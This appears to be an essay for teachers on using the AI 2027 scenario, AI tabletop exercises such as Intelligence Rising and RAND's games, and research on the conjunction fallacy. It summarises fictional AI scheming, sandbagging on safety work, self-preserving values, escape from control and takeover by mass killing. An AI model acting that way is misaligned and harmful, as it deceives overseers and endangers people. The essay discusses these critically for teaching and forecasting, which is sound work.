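In AI 2027, OpenBrain trains Agent-4 to follow a written set of principles, including honesty, but the people and models grading it can confirm that an answer is honest only where they can check the facts. Elsewhere, a model that only seems honest scores just as well. Most of the training rewards success at difficult tasks. Without anyone giving it a bad goal, Agent-4 ends up wanting to do research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid losing power, and it treats the principles the way a profit-seeking chief executive treats regulations. The story is a better introduction to misalignment in current systems than the paperclip maximizer, because Agent-4's goals come from training rather than a badly worded instruction.

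Agent-4 then plans to make its successor loyal to Agent-4 instead of the company. Researchers notice that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some safety tasks, as if it had been putting effort into sabotaging them. Each warning sign also has an innocent explanation. In October a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with the Chinese project two months behind.

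In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 wins power mainly by being an excellent adviser and lobbyist. In 2028 the United States and China, each afraid of the other's weapons, set up economic zones where AI directs the building of robots and factories. The following year they agree to replace both countries' AIs with Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve everybody but actually serves the two misaligned AIs that designed it. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills most people with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

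In the slowdown ending, the company delays, switches to a safer way of building AI and finds that a few months were enough. The rest is similar to the other ending, and the two countries again make a deal, but this time the American AI is aligned and the Chinese one isn't. The team thinks slowing down is the better choice at the fork, but doesn't recommend either branch as a plan.

### Five forecasts, and what they did to the story

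The website also has five research supplements. AI Futures Project's *Research* lists the claims they support, and Lifland explained on AXRP how most of the supplements contributed to the story.

| Forecast | Claim it supports | Connection to the story |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | By 2027, companies train AI with 1,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4 and run hundreds of thousands of AI research assistants | Mostly finished early, and the team put its numbers straight into the story |
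| Timelines | AI outperforms the best human programmers in 2027 | Done later, mainly to explain a date already in the story |
| Takeoff | Superintelligence follows about a year after that | Done later, but it helped the team space out the milestones |
| AI goals | Superhuman AIs don't have the goals their developers intended | Began as a list of possible goals, from which the team chose the one they thought likeliest |
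| Security | Spies steal models and research secrets | Dean, who wrote it, also worked on these parts of the story |

The date in AI 2027 reflected Kokotajlo's estimate when the team started writing, rather than the output of a model. At that point 2027 was roughly his median for AI that could do essentially all human work, meaning he thought it as likely to arrive before then as after. By publication his median had slipped to 2028, and Lifland's median for a superhuman programmer was 2030. The team largely left the story's dates alone because moving them back a year or two would have taken a lot of work. They defended 2027 as one of the most likely single years, which is a weaker claim than saying such AI will probably arrive by then. Someone who gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance, and each later year a smaller one, may still expect to wait until after 2030.

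For each milestone in the takeoff forecast, the team estimated how long human researchers would need to reach it without AI, then shortened that time according to how much AI would speed them up. If people would need five years and AI makes research ten times as fast, the step takes six months. The estimates of human research time and AI speedup are both largely guesses. The team thought the progress they describe in 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

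### Why write a forecast as a story?

One reason to write a forecast as a story is that it forces the writers to make specific claims that can turn out to be wrong, such as "a Chinese spy steals the model in February 2027," rather than vague ones like "AI could become dangerous." The team wanted people to be able to look back years later and see who had been right.

Writing out every step also shows writers which steps are hard to justify. This is the best argument for the format, and it applies to students as much as to professional forecasters. Lifland told AXRP that the team spent some time trying to write a good ending that didn't depend on solving alignment in two or three months. They couldn't find a believable political route to a longer delay, so the published ending relies on luck. But writers may fail to find a believable path either because none exists or because they haven't thought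 of it yet. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a later scenario by the same team, describes the American and Chinese governments delaying superintelligence until 2040. The team presents it as a recommendation, though they think it plausible enough to aim for.

The third reason is that people read stories. Lifland says a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument and is easier to finish. *AI 2027*'s readers included Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). This reason differs in kind from the other two, because a story can feel real without being any more likely. The probability objection is based on this point.

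Lifland acknowledges that a detailed forecast is less likely to be true than a vague one, but gives people more to argue about. He also says that a story made only of the most likely events would be too dull. If something extraordinary has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month, the chance that it happens at least once in thirty months is about 60 per cent, but a writer who always picks the most likely outcome for each month will never include it. So the team included some surprises on purpose, and Lifland thinks they probably should have included more.

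### What critics found

The most damaging criticism came from Peter Johnson and later the blogger titotal, who found problems in the model behind the timelines forecast. The model relies on a measure from the evaluation group METR called the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete with a given reliability. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR found that the horizon for coding tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and about every four months after that.

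The predictions drawn from this trend depend heavily on whether the doubling time stays constant or shrinks. Suppose an AI can handle one-hour tasks today and its horizon doubles every four months. It would reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, after eleven doublings, or 44 months. If each doubling instead took 10 per cent less time than the one before, the AI would get there in about 27 months, and its horizon would become infinite after 40. A few early data points can fit either curve fairly well. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that people disagree strongly about this assumption and that it can lead to vastly different predictions. They add that nobody knows what horizon an AI would need before it could replace a company's programmers.

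The team took criticism seriously and offered $100 for each error found. By July 2025, its corrections had pushed its median date for a superhuman programmer back by a year and a half. In December it also replaced a graph whose curve it had generated incorrectly. Lifland told AXRP that titotal made some good points about the model but was too dismissive of this kind of work in general. He is right that the plot doesn't need that particular curve. But the curve made the date look better supported than it was, because readers who saw a graph next to a named month would naturally think the graph had produced the date.

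Lifland says the title contributed to readers' focus on the year more than the team had expected. In November 2025, the team added a note near the top of the website saying that they don't know when human-level AI will arrive and that their median estimates were later than 2027. The note would have been much more useful if it had been there on the day the scenario was published.

The team doesn't strongly believe some of the story's most memorable details. Lifland recalls giving the specific goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. When his interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked why a superintelligence would wait more than two years before killing everyone, Lifland said the team had no strong view on the timing. He also thinks it less than 50 per cent likely that a misaligned AI would kill all humans, since keeping them alive would take so few of its resources. A teacher who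 assigns the race ending should tell students this, because they will probably remember the killing.

The tone also invites criticism. The team jokes that Alexander wrote "the fun parts of the story" and they wrote the boring ones, and some of the fun parts are hard to take seriously. After the takeover, for example, bioengineered creatures that are to humans "what corgis are to wolves" sit in offices approving of everything the AI does. Even a sympathetic introduction to the subject can slide into film references, as when Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, introduced his conversation with Kokotajlo by asking when Skynet would be fully operational.

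In AI 2027, most people underestimate AI partly because superintelligence "sounds like science fiction". This is a fair warning to readers who would dismiss the scenario for the same reason, but it doesn't show that any particular sceptic is wrong. In the race ending, the AI hides its intentions so well between the end of 2027 and 2030 that most people think alignment has succeeded. If the real world looked peaceful in 2029, that would fit the race ending as well as a happy one, so a class can't test this part of the story by waiting to see what happens.

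### How it has aged

The team graded its own predictions in February 2026. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) concluded that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65 per cent of the story's pace. At that rate, a year of progress in the story would take about a year and a half. They raised the figure to about 75 per cent in July, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70 to 90 per cent.

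The individual results were mixed. The team had expected AI to score 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test that uses real software problems, but the best score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a separate survey in which forecasters also overestimated the score on that test and underestimated revenue, so the story format probably didn't cause these errors.

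The faulty graph caused confusion here as well. METR's time horizons have grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central curve from the team's original model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the team first published. On this measure, AI progress looks either roughly on schedule or about a third slower than forecast, depending on which curve a teacher uses.

Most of the story's descriptions of 2025 held up, although *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* notes that some were easy because they were already true. The story puts OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real gap between the top American companies was at most about two months. This error matters to the plot because if several American companies are nearly tied, a vote by one company's committee can't slow the race by itself, and the choice in October 2027 looks much less decisive.

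The team's forecasts have moved both earlier and later. When it released a new model in December 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace all of a company's programmers was late 2029. After press coverage of the model, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* in January to correct misunderstandings. Some of the confusion arose because journalists attributed the dates in the graph on the model's front page to Kokotajlo, who is better known. The graph was correctly labelled as showing Lifland's dates, which were later than Kokotajlo's.

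The dates then began moving closer again. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028, partly because *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) found that AI agents were improving at programming faster than expected. By August, his median was November 2027.

The biggest change came in November 2026, after METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimates that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level reached five months earlier than in the story. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4 per cent. All of them now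 think that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

This is the best evidence so far for the story's central mechanism, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, but it is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

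Well-informed people still disagree about what will happen next. In late November, Patel reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) that Kokotajlo saw a more than 50 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AIs more competent than any human expert. The researcher Ege Erdil put the chance at about 20 per cent. Both thought the situation was serious enough that the world needs a plan.

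### A wrong date and a wrong mechanism

These revisions mostly change dates, and for teaching, a wrong date usually matters less than a wrong explanation of how events unfold. If AI overtook human programmers in 2031 instead of 2027 and everything else followed as described, students who had learned how automated research could outpace safety work, or why rivalry makes it hard to stop, would still have learned something true.

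Suppose the superhuman programmer arrives in March 2027, as the story predicts, but research barely speeds up because companies lack the computing power to test all its ideas. Students would have learned a false account of how AI develops from the story, and they might apply it to the next forecast. The correct date could even make this more likely, because it would seem to confirm the rest of the story.

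A wrong date can still do harm, for example to a student who abandons a degree because they expect the world to change by 2027. The dates also affect why some events in the story happen. The committee votes to continue because China is two months behind and AI is improving every week. If the same progress took ten years, which Lifland considers possible, governments would have time for treaties and several changes of leadership, and the committee's choice might be very different.

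The team's grades mainly test the forecast's timing. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions concern computing power, and none of the grades for 2025 can show whether a system like Agent-4 would scheme against its makers. The incidents Anthropic disclosed in 2026 are more relevant to that question, but the recklessness it found in them is closer to the behavior of Agent-3, which is too focused on producing impressive results but doesn't plot against anyone. The step from Agent-3's faults to Agent-4's deliberate deception is still a prediction.

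### Taking it apart in class

Few sources document how teachers use *AI 2027*. The clearest case is the Harvard AI safety course, which pairs the scenario with the essay on AI as a normal technology. The pairing is sensible because the two disagree about mechanisms as well as dates. A book club's folder on the University of Maryland computer science department's website contains Douthat's interview with Kokotajlo, but that doesn't show that the club read the scenario.

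No study has measured what students learn from *AI 2027*. Lifland thinks people who come to AI safety through the scenario probably understand the danger more clearly than those who come to it in other ways. But this is his impression, and it concerns people who were interested enough to stay.

A class can get more from the scenario by labeling each step as observed, extrapolated or invented than by debating whether it is convincing. An observed step has already happened. An extrapolated step continues a trend or follows from evidence that students can name. An invented step is there because the story needed a specific event. Students should date the labels, since some of them change.

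| Step in the story | April 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents make substantial changes to code on their own | Extrapolated | Observed |
| AI speeds up AI research | Extrapolated | Partly observed, from evidence that is mostly secret |
| Training produces an AI that schemes against its makers | Extrapolated from experiments | Extrapolated |
| China steals Agent-2 in February 2027 | Invented, with a forecast arguing that such a theft is plausible | Invented |
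| The committee votes 6–4 to continue | Invented | Invented |
| Consensus-1 kills humanity in 2030 | Invented | Invented |

Students will disagree about some of these, which is useful. One might call the theft extrapolated because governments have always stolen valuable secrets. Another might reply that this history supports predicting theft in general, but not the theft of a complete model in a particular month.

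The team helps by marking where its confidence drops. It calls the forecast through 2026 "substantially more grounded" than the rest, because the team could mostly extend existing trends up to then. It compares forecasting as far as October 2027 to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes April 2027 as the last point that feels anything like a robust prediction, which is why the team's tabletop exercise starts there.

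Students can next remove each invented event and check whether the story still works. Without the killings in 2030, people have still lost control of their future, so the main warning survives. Removing the theft leaves China much further behind in October 2027 and gives the committee a better reason to pause, so the theft matters more to the argument than its two paragraphs suggest. Students can also change the assumption that advanced models stop reasoning in readable English. The team says that if the models kept doing so, misalignment would be much easier to notice and the story would be more optimistic.

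Students can then find the first step they don't believe and write what happens instead. The team offered $2,500 for good alternative scenarios, and Lifland was disappointed by how few exciting ones arrived. Before they begin, students should write down a probability for the step they are rejecting and what they would expect to see within a year if they were wrong. For instance, someone who thinks automated research will stall for lack of computing power might expect Anthropic's pace to stay near twice its historical rate even as its models get much better at programming.

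## Role-playing the arrival of advanced AI

In a tabletop exercise, each player controls only one government or company and the others may ruin their plan, whereas a student who rewrites part of *AI 2027* decides what all of them do. The best-documented exercise about advanced AI is Intelligence Rising. According to *Intelligence Rising*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), it began with a visit to Oxford in 2017, when the researcher Shahar Avin joined a three-person role-play about the future of AI that "did not end well".

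Avin and his collaborators developed their own version from 2018, at first with almost no rules. Players picked roles such as president, general or head of a charity and could try anything they had time for. A facilitator ran the game and decided what happened. Avin and colleagues told players to be realistic but not too cautious, so about one action in ten should be something they thought their character had only a 10 per cent chance of doing. One game ended in 2035 with 17 per cent unemployment, a basic income that kept most people content, and China preparing to send 10,000 settlers to Mars. Someone had also built a human-level AI, and informed sources' estimates of the chance that it was safe ranged from 25 to 75 per cent.

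Such games were hard to compare, and they depended heavily on what the facilitator found plausible. In 2019 the team spent five days in Oxford turning the role-play into a structured game with four teams: the American and Chinese governments, Alphabet and Tencent. A "technology tree" showed which advances had to come before others. The tree offered so many options that some players chose at random, so the 2020 online version has only two lanes, one for language and models of the world and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments.

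### One round

A session has four to six rounds of about half an hour, and each round represents two years. The players' slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, give the basic rules. Each team has a budget and separate scores for hard power (military force), soft power (influence) and cyber power (hacking). A team wins by leading every other team by three points on one of these scores for a full turn, or by safely developing transformative AI. Everybody loses if global stability falls to zero or if any team builds transformative AI without enough safety work.

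The round below is invented, but its moves resemble ones that Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*.

1. The facilitator describes the state of the world. Automated propaganda is spreading, and global stability has dropped from 7 out of 10 to 5.
2. The teams negotiate. The American government offers Alphabet money to develop autonomous weapons, while the Chinese government's players and Tencent's plan their turn together at one table.
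3. Each team chooses two actions, at least one of them public, without knowing what the others have chosen. Alphabet announces a joint safety project with the government and secretly tries to hire Tencent's best researchers. China announces new chip factories and secretly sends hackers after Alphabet's research.
4. Each team assigns all its AI researchers to projects. Alphabet has four units of "talent", worth one die each. It can put all four on the next big advance, or two on the advance and two on safety.
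5. The facilitator rolls the dice, and a five or six is a success. China learns privately that its hackers got in. Alphabet doesn't find out.

The fourth step shows why a company that believes in safety might still put it off. If one success is enough, Alphabet has an 80 per cent chance of making the advance with four dice and a 56 per cent chance with two. Safety work therefore reduces the team's chance of advancing in a race it thinks it might lose.

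The facilitator has to decide what happens when a government tries to nationalise Alphabet, because no rule specifies the outcome. If the government is American, the facilitator usually adds rolls for opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. If teams have signed a treaty, the facilitator may ask each of them in secret whether it will comply. Finally, any team that builds transformative AI rolls to see whether it is safe. Often more than one team builds it in the last round. If two teams each have a 70 per cent chance of a safe system, the chance that both are safe is 49 per cent.

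### What happened in 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Seven took place in university courses and five at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. Others took place at AI companies, think tanks, insurers and student groups. In at least 25 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to, so they knew far more about the subject than an ordinary computing class would.

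When research was public, the companies almost always raced. They spent a lot of time telling governments how much AI safety mattered, but neglected it in their own research until the end. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events, and it often surprised the victims late in the game. Government teams mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared. Some were still working on misinformation when companies were close to transformative AI.

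In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported that players acting as governments sometimes resorted to military action when they saw themselves as falling behind.

Players rarely agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, and when they did, somebody usually broke the agreement. The games that went well nearly always involved cooperation, and it helped if that began early. Some groups avoided a catastrophe by pausing before anyone reached transformative AI. But no team that had such a system delayed deploying it over safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.

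The evidence for all this is mostly what three facilitators remember. They filled in a record form after only 17 of the 43 games. For the study, each listed recurring patterns, and they then sorted the lists into groups in a session led by a colleague who hadn't run any of the games. They usually write "often" or "in most games" instead of giving a count, so it is hard to say how many games ended badly. The facilitators also designed the game, co-wrote the study and had been exchanging lessons for years, so their similar lists are not independent observations. They admit all of this and add that they are alike in age, gender and academic affiliation.

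The results depend on who plays. Teams acting as China took AI safety at least as seriously as teams acting as the United States, but most players were from Europe and North America, so this is mainly evidence of how those players imagine China. The facilitators noticed that even American players had trouble switching from playing a Democratic president to playing a Republican one after an in-game election.

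### Playing the AI, and advising the president

In Intelligence Rising, a bad dice roll produces a misaligned system, whereas in the AI Futures Project's exercise a person plays the AI. Adler, who wrote about his game in June 2025, played the AI alongside about a dozen people, whose roles included a US president, a chief of staff and the whole AI safety community, represented by one man. In the game, AI improved at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. Adler rolled dice for his character's values and got an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

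When a player controls the AI, someone at the table is looking for a way around every safeguard. This also makes misalignment less mysterious than it is in *The Terminator*, because the player can explain afterwards why each move made sense. A teacher could keep the dice roll secret so the other players have to judge whether the AI's advice is honest.

In April 2025, Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative and Model UN club ran a half-day crisis simulation that students had designed for faculty. The faculty represented governments, companies and other organisations. Georgia Tech's *Faculty, Students Pilot AI Crisis Simulation* describes how the students bombarded them with invented press releases and intelligence reports. After a fictional World Health Organization report that AI-enabled pathogens were spreading across Central Asia, the player representing China closed the borders and brought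 back pandemic lockdowns, which caused confusion and economic trouble worldwide. As tension grew over Taiwan, the player representing OpenAI used the slogan "A free Taiwan is a fee Taiwan" to push for military contracts.

Parv Mahajan, who directed the simulation, said he couldn't have predicted the lockdown and that it showed how unprepared countries might react. His surprise is a good reason to use live players. But the lockdown shows only how one member of staff reacted, five years after COVID-19, to a report that students had written, and China's leaders might react differently.

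RAND's "Day After" games are shorter and have no winner. *"Day After" AGI Games* says that RAND has run hundreds of them. Each takes two hours, needs no preparation and has ten to sixteen participants. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which current and former officials and policy analysts played the president's senior security advisers. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the attackers turn out to be AI agents that no one controls, and they have begun taking over factories.

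RAND writes both turns in advance, so the exercise can't show that AI agents are likely to escape. It is meant to find out what officials would need if they did. Participants wanted a way to trace such an attack quickly, secure backup communications, and a plan for shutting down infected systems. Many thought the United States would currently struggle to respond. These are opinions, and 33 of the 50 participants were analysts, not current or former officials, but a government can act on them without believing the whole scenario.

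### What players learn that readers don't

Readers of *AI 2027* know Agent-4's goals before the committee votes, so voting to continue looks foolish. RAND's participants had to advise the president without knowing who had launched a cyberattack. They thought an attack by China would be an act of war, and that the United States should then prepare for a Chinese move on Taiwan. But if a rogue AI was responsible, the United States would need China's help at once to stop it spreading. Doing both would be very hard, so participants looked for steps that would be useful whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and protecting critical infrastructure. A story can describe this way of thinking, but readers don't have to practise it because they can read on to learn who was responsible.

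Role-play is also good at showing how other people's incentives affect someone's judgement. Many Intelligence Rising players arrived knowing about AI safety, and some still cut corners when they ran a company. A player who has just skipped the safety research because Tencent was one advance behind has a better idea of how a decent person might do it than someone reading about a reckless chief executive, who can easily blame greed. Students at Carleton who argue from the position of a character in a story get some of this experience, but the plot has already settled what the other characters do.

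Avin and colleagues cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on predicting the decisions people make in conflicts. Both experts and novices predicted very poorly when asked to imagine themselves in another person's position. Groups that acted out the conflict were much more accurate. This suggests that the interaction matters, because one person thinking alone can't keep track of several people reacting to each other. However, those researchers could check the predictions against real decisions, which nobody can yet do for a race to superintelligence.

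The case for time pressure is weaker. *Rehearsing the Future* argues that making urgent, ethically difficult decisions builds a "muscle memory" that written strategies can't. This is plausible for a company practising its own response to an accident, but most students will never advise a president, and a single afternoon is not much practice. They may still learn which questions they forget to ask under time pressure.

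The facilitators of Intelligence Rising believe the game can greatly change what players think, and that people who arrive confident about the future of AI leave with more respect for the uncertainty. But they describe these as impressions from conversations during and just after games. When they wrote, a separate study using surveys and interviews was still under way.

### When the rules decide the ending

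The main objection to these exercises is that their findings repeat beliefs the designers built into the rules. This is partly true of Intelligence Rising. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early. A government team also gets only two policy actions every two years, so it is unsurprising that governments were slow. Similarly, American governments rarely nationalised companies, but the rules made them pass extra rolls to do it. The technology tree leads to transformative AI, so players may take a long time to reach it but can't discover that it is impossible.

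The racing is weak evidence too, because a team can win by being the first to build transformative AI safely. The refusal to delay deployment is more interesting, since the rules allowed a delay and the facilitator offered one. But the players knew the workshop was nearly over, so a team that waited past the last round would get nothing, even though a real company might get a safer product by waiting a year.

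In games with fewer rules, the players' shared beliefs can decide the outcome. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a game whose players included well-known AI thinkers and former government officials. When the AI went rogue, the players had every server in the world unplugged, but it had already escaped to a few other computers. They lost because they largely agreed that the AI would probably find some way to outmanoeuvre everyone. The ending therefore reflects what they believed, though they may have been right.

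Military teachers have had the same trouble for two centuries. War Room's *Back to the Basics in Wargaming*, from the US Army War College, explains that teaching games usually have strict rules to keep a complicated war manageable. Those rules can make the game too abstract to be realistic, or take up so much attention that students and instructors learn little else. Players who chose technologies at random in the early version of Intelligence Rising had this second problem. Prussian officers let an experienced director decide the results of their own rule-heavy game, but then complained that nobody knew how to direct it properly.

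The college's latest solution is to have language models help instructors judge the moves in a three-day exercise about an invasion of Taiwan. Instructors thought it worked well, though they had to correct things the models made up. In the first version, they didn't tell the model how to judge the plans, so it used its own criteria, such as how well each side worked with allies. Using a model saves time, but it moves the hidden assumptions from the instructor to the software, where students will find them harder to question.

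The instructors also changed some outcomes on purpose, for example to make students spend resources on recovering a disabled ship, which is reasonable in teaching. Intelligence Rising is also mainly a teaching game, and a rule that produces a race, like Forster's loaded ending, does little harm until people treat the result as evidence. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that running the games significantly increased their own worry about a war over AI. They could fairly have learned from the players that an attack can seem justified to the losing side. But their rules partly determined how often that situation came up, so the games provide little evidence about how likely such a war is.

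CSER says one purpose of the game is to make transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible", and a game can do that whether or not they are plausible. The designers also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, so that players would consider that it could happen that fast. They were lucky, because by 2024 the game's pace had turned out to be surprisingly accurate.

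One remedy is to change the starting conditions and play again. A class could begin with an inspection treaty already in force, let AI progress stall halfway up the tree, or keep the number of rounds secret. If teams still race when the rules no longer reward it, the rules are less likely to be the cause. The early free-form games varied the roles. Their designers concluded that groups without AI laboratories, or power over them, rarely affected the outcome, but a facilitator had decided how much those groups could achieve. The dice in Adler's game usefully vary the AI's values, but not how fast it improves.

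Another remedy is to let a sceptic run the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would like other teams to develop and run similar exercises, and they acknowledge that they have recruited new facilitators through their own professional networks. Their facilitators already differ somewhat in how they judge whether an advanced system is safe, and that judgement can decide whether everybody loses. A teacher could easily test the facilitator's influence by giving the same ten moves to two facilitators, one worried about catastrophic AI risk and one not, and asking each to write down what happens next. If they disagree about whether an unplugged AI could survive, students will see that this assumption affects the outcome more than most of the moves do.

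The last safeguard is the discussion afterwards. In Avin and colleagues' version, the facilitator reveals the secret actions, players record any disagreements with how the facilitator resolved their moves, and everyone hears that the game assumes fast progress. This is the easiest safeguard to use in a class, but it only works if players are willing to object, and those who enjoyed playing a role such as president may be reluctant to.

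In *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, Yixiong and Parv explain that students at Georgia Tech adapted the AI Futures Project's exercise for people with little technical background. It was one of the few things that attracted senior faculty, "even if they thought the game conditions were ridiculous". That reaction is a mild form of the dismissal objection, and it is a good starting point for discussion. Each sceptic could name the most ridiculous condition and propose a replacement, and the group could then replay one turn under the new condition to see whether anyone acts differently. The Georgia Tech faculty would probably have been willing to try this.

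## Whether vivid stories distort judgments of probability

One objection to written scenarios and role-playing games is that a vivid story feels more likely than it is. This objection suits people who doubt that AI is dangerous, but its two best-known sources, Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, both take the possibility of an AI catastrophe very seriously.

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, supposes that people get their sense of which futures are realistic partly from films, television and novels. If so, they will overestimate the probability of futures that make good stories, which he calls good-story bias. Hardly any films show humanity suddenly dying out without warning, because that would be less entertaining than heroes fighting off robot warriors. Sudden extinction can therefore seem far-fetched even if it is more likely.

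Bostrom thinks correcting for this bias would shift probability from exciting disasters to boring ones, and might raise the total. In the same paper, he lists a badly programmed superintelligence among the threats to humanity's future, and he considers it misguided to put the overall chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent.

Yudkowsky uses "generalization from fictional evidence" to mean drawing conclusions about the real world from events that an author made up. He first used the phrase in a 2003 talk, according to *Generalization From Fictional Evidence* by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461. In his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he points out that a forecaster can spread belief over many possibilities or admit to not knowing, while a novelist has to pick one. He illustrates this with a parody of a novel in which the hero's weapon is a titanium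 sword with 30 per cent probability and a crowbar with 20 per cent. People then give all the author's choices a short name, such as "*The Matrix*", and ask whether it will happen as if it were a single claim.

A film can distort people's judgments of probability even if they don't believe it. Yudkowsky complains that when he brings up very smart AI, people ask whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the film were a historical precedent. He once caught himself doing something similar. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain-computer interfaces, Yudkowsky indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, then remembered that the character was fictional.

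Yudkowsky objects even to calling *The Matrix* an example. That is too strict for teaching, because a film can illustrate an argument without being evidence for its conclusion. Skynet can help a student understand why a system might resist being switched off, but the student should then be able to make the argument without mentioning Skynet.

### Ten likely steps

Under the conjunction rule, the probability that two things both happen can't be higher than the probability that one of them does: P(A and B) ≤ P(A). For example, a day can't be more likely to be rainy and windy than to be rainy, because every rainy, windy day is also a rainy day.

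Small doubts therefore add up over a long story. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each is 90 per cent likely given that the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. A reader who found every step convincing would probably find the whole story convincing too, although more likely than not at least one step will fail to happen. The chance of the whole story is about 60 per cent if each step is 95 per cent likely, and about 11 per cent if each is 80 per cent likely.

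This arithmetic is easy to misuse against a scenario. In *AI 2027*, China's theft of a model makes the committee more likely to vote to continue, so a student who estimates the vote's probability without considering the theft will set it too low. A critic can also make any story look very unlikely by splitting its steps without raising the probability of each one. If a 90 per cent step becomes two steps, each should be about 95 per cent likely.

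The 35 per cent is also the probability of that particular story, and the ending may be much more likely. Suppose that whenever the story breaks down, other events lead to the same ending half the time. The probability of the ending is then 35 per cent plus half of the remaining 65, or 67.5 per cent. So a critic who multiplies the probabilities of the steps in *AI 2027* has shown very little about whether people will lose control of AI by some other route.

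### What the experiments found

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) examined how people intuitively judge the probability of combinations of events. In July 1982, the researchers questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended.

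The geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very high answers, was 0.14 per cent for the break alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and the break together. The two events together can't be more likely than the break alone, yet professionals rated them more than three times as likely.

Students made the same mistake about a flood. On average, they estimated a 2.2 per cent chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and a 3.1 per cent chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood.

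Faulty reasoning may explain only part of these results. Nobody saw both versions of a question, so the forecasters who read about Poland may have considered a cause of a break that the others had overlooked, and reasonably raised their estimates. If so, the answers to the shorter question were too low, and the added detail helped correct this.

That explanation doesn't work when the same people judge both statements. In the best-known example, students read about Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. Most ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". When Tversky and Kahneman described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked the two statements correctly. This is awkward for teachers who use fiction, since well-drawn characters are one of its main advantages over case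 studies.

Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman described a businessman under police investigation to 171 students, who ranked several possible findings by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23 per cent of students ranked it above his being a drug addict. When the finding was that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police", 50 per cent did, although specifying a motive can't make the killing more probable, because it excludes killings for any other reason. The effect was typical of motives that explained the act, seemed fairly likely and wouldn't have occurred to the reader. A good scenario writer tries to supply that kind of reason at every step.

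Explaining the conjunction rule helps, but perhaps least with vivid stories, where students most need it. In a problem about betting on dice, 76 per cent of 88 Stanford students accepted the argument that a longer sequence can't be more probable than a shorter one it contains. A similar argument about Linda was much less effective. A teacher who explains the rule before handing out a story shouldn't assume that students will then avoid the error.

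Later experiments confirm that people break the rule, but don't show that they always do or that stories are always the cause. Wong, Cheng, Feldman and colleagues repeated a 2001 study in a preregistered experiment with 1,032 participants. They found the effect for Linda but not for another character, James, and found no support for the idea that people simply misunderstand the wording.

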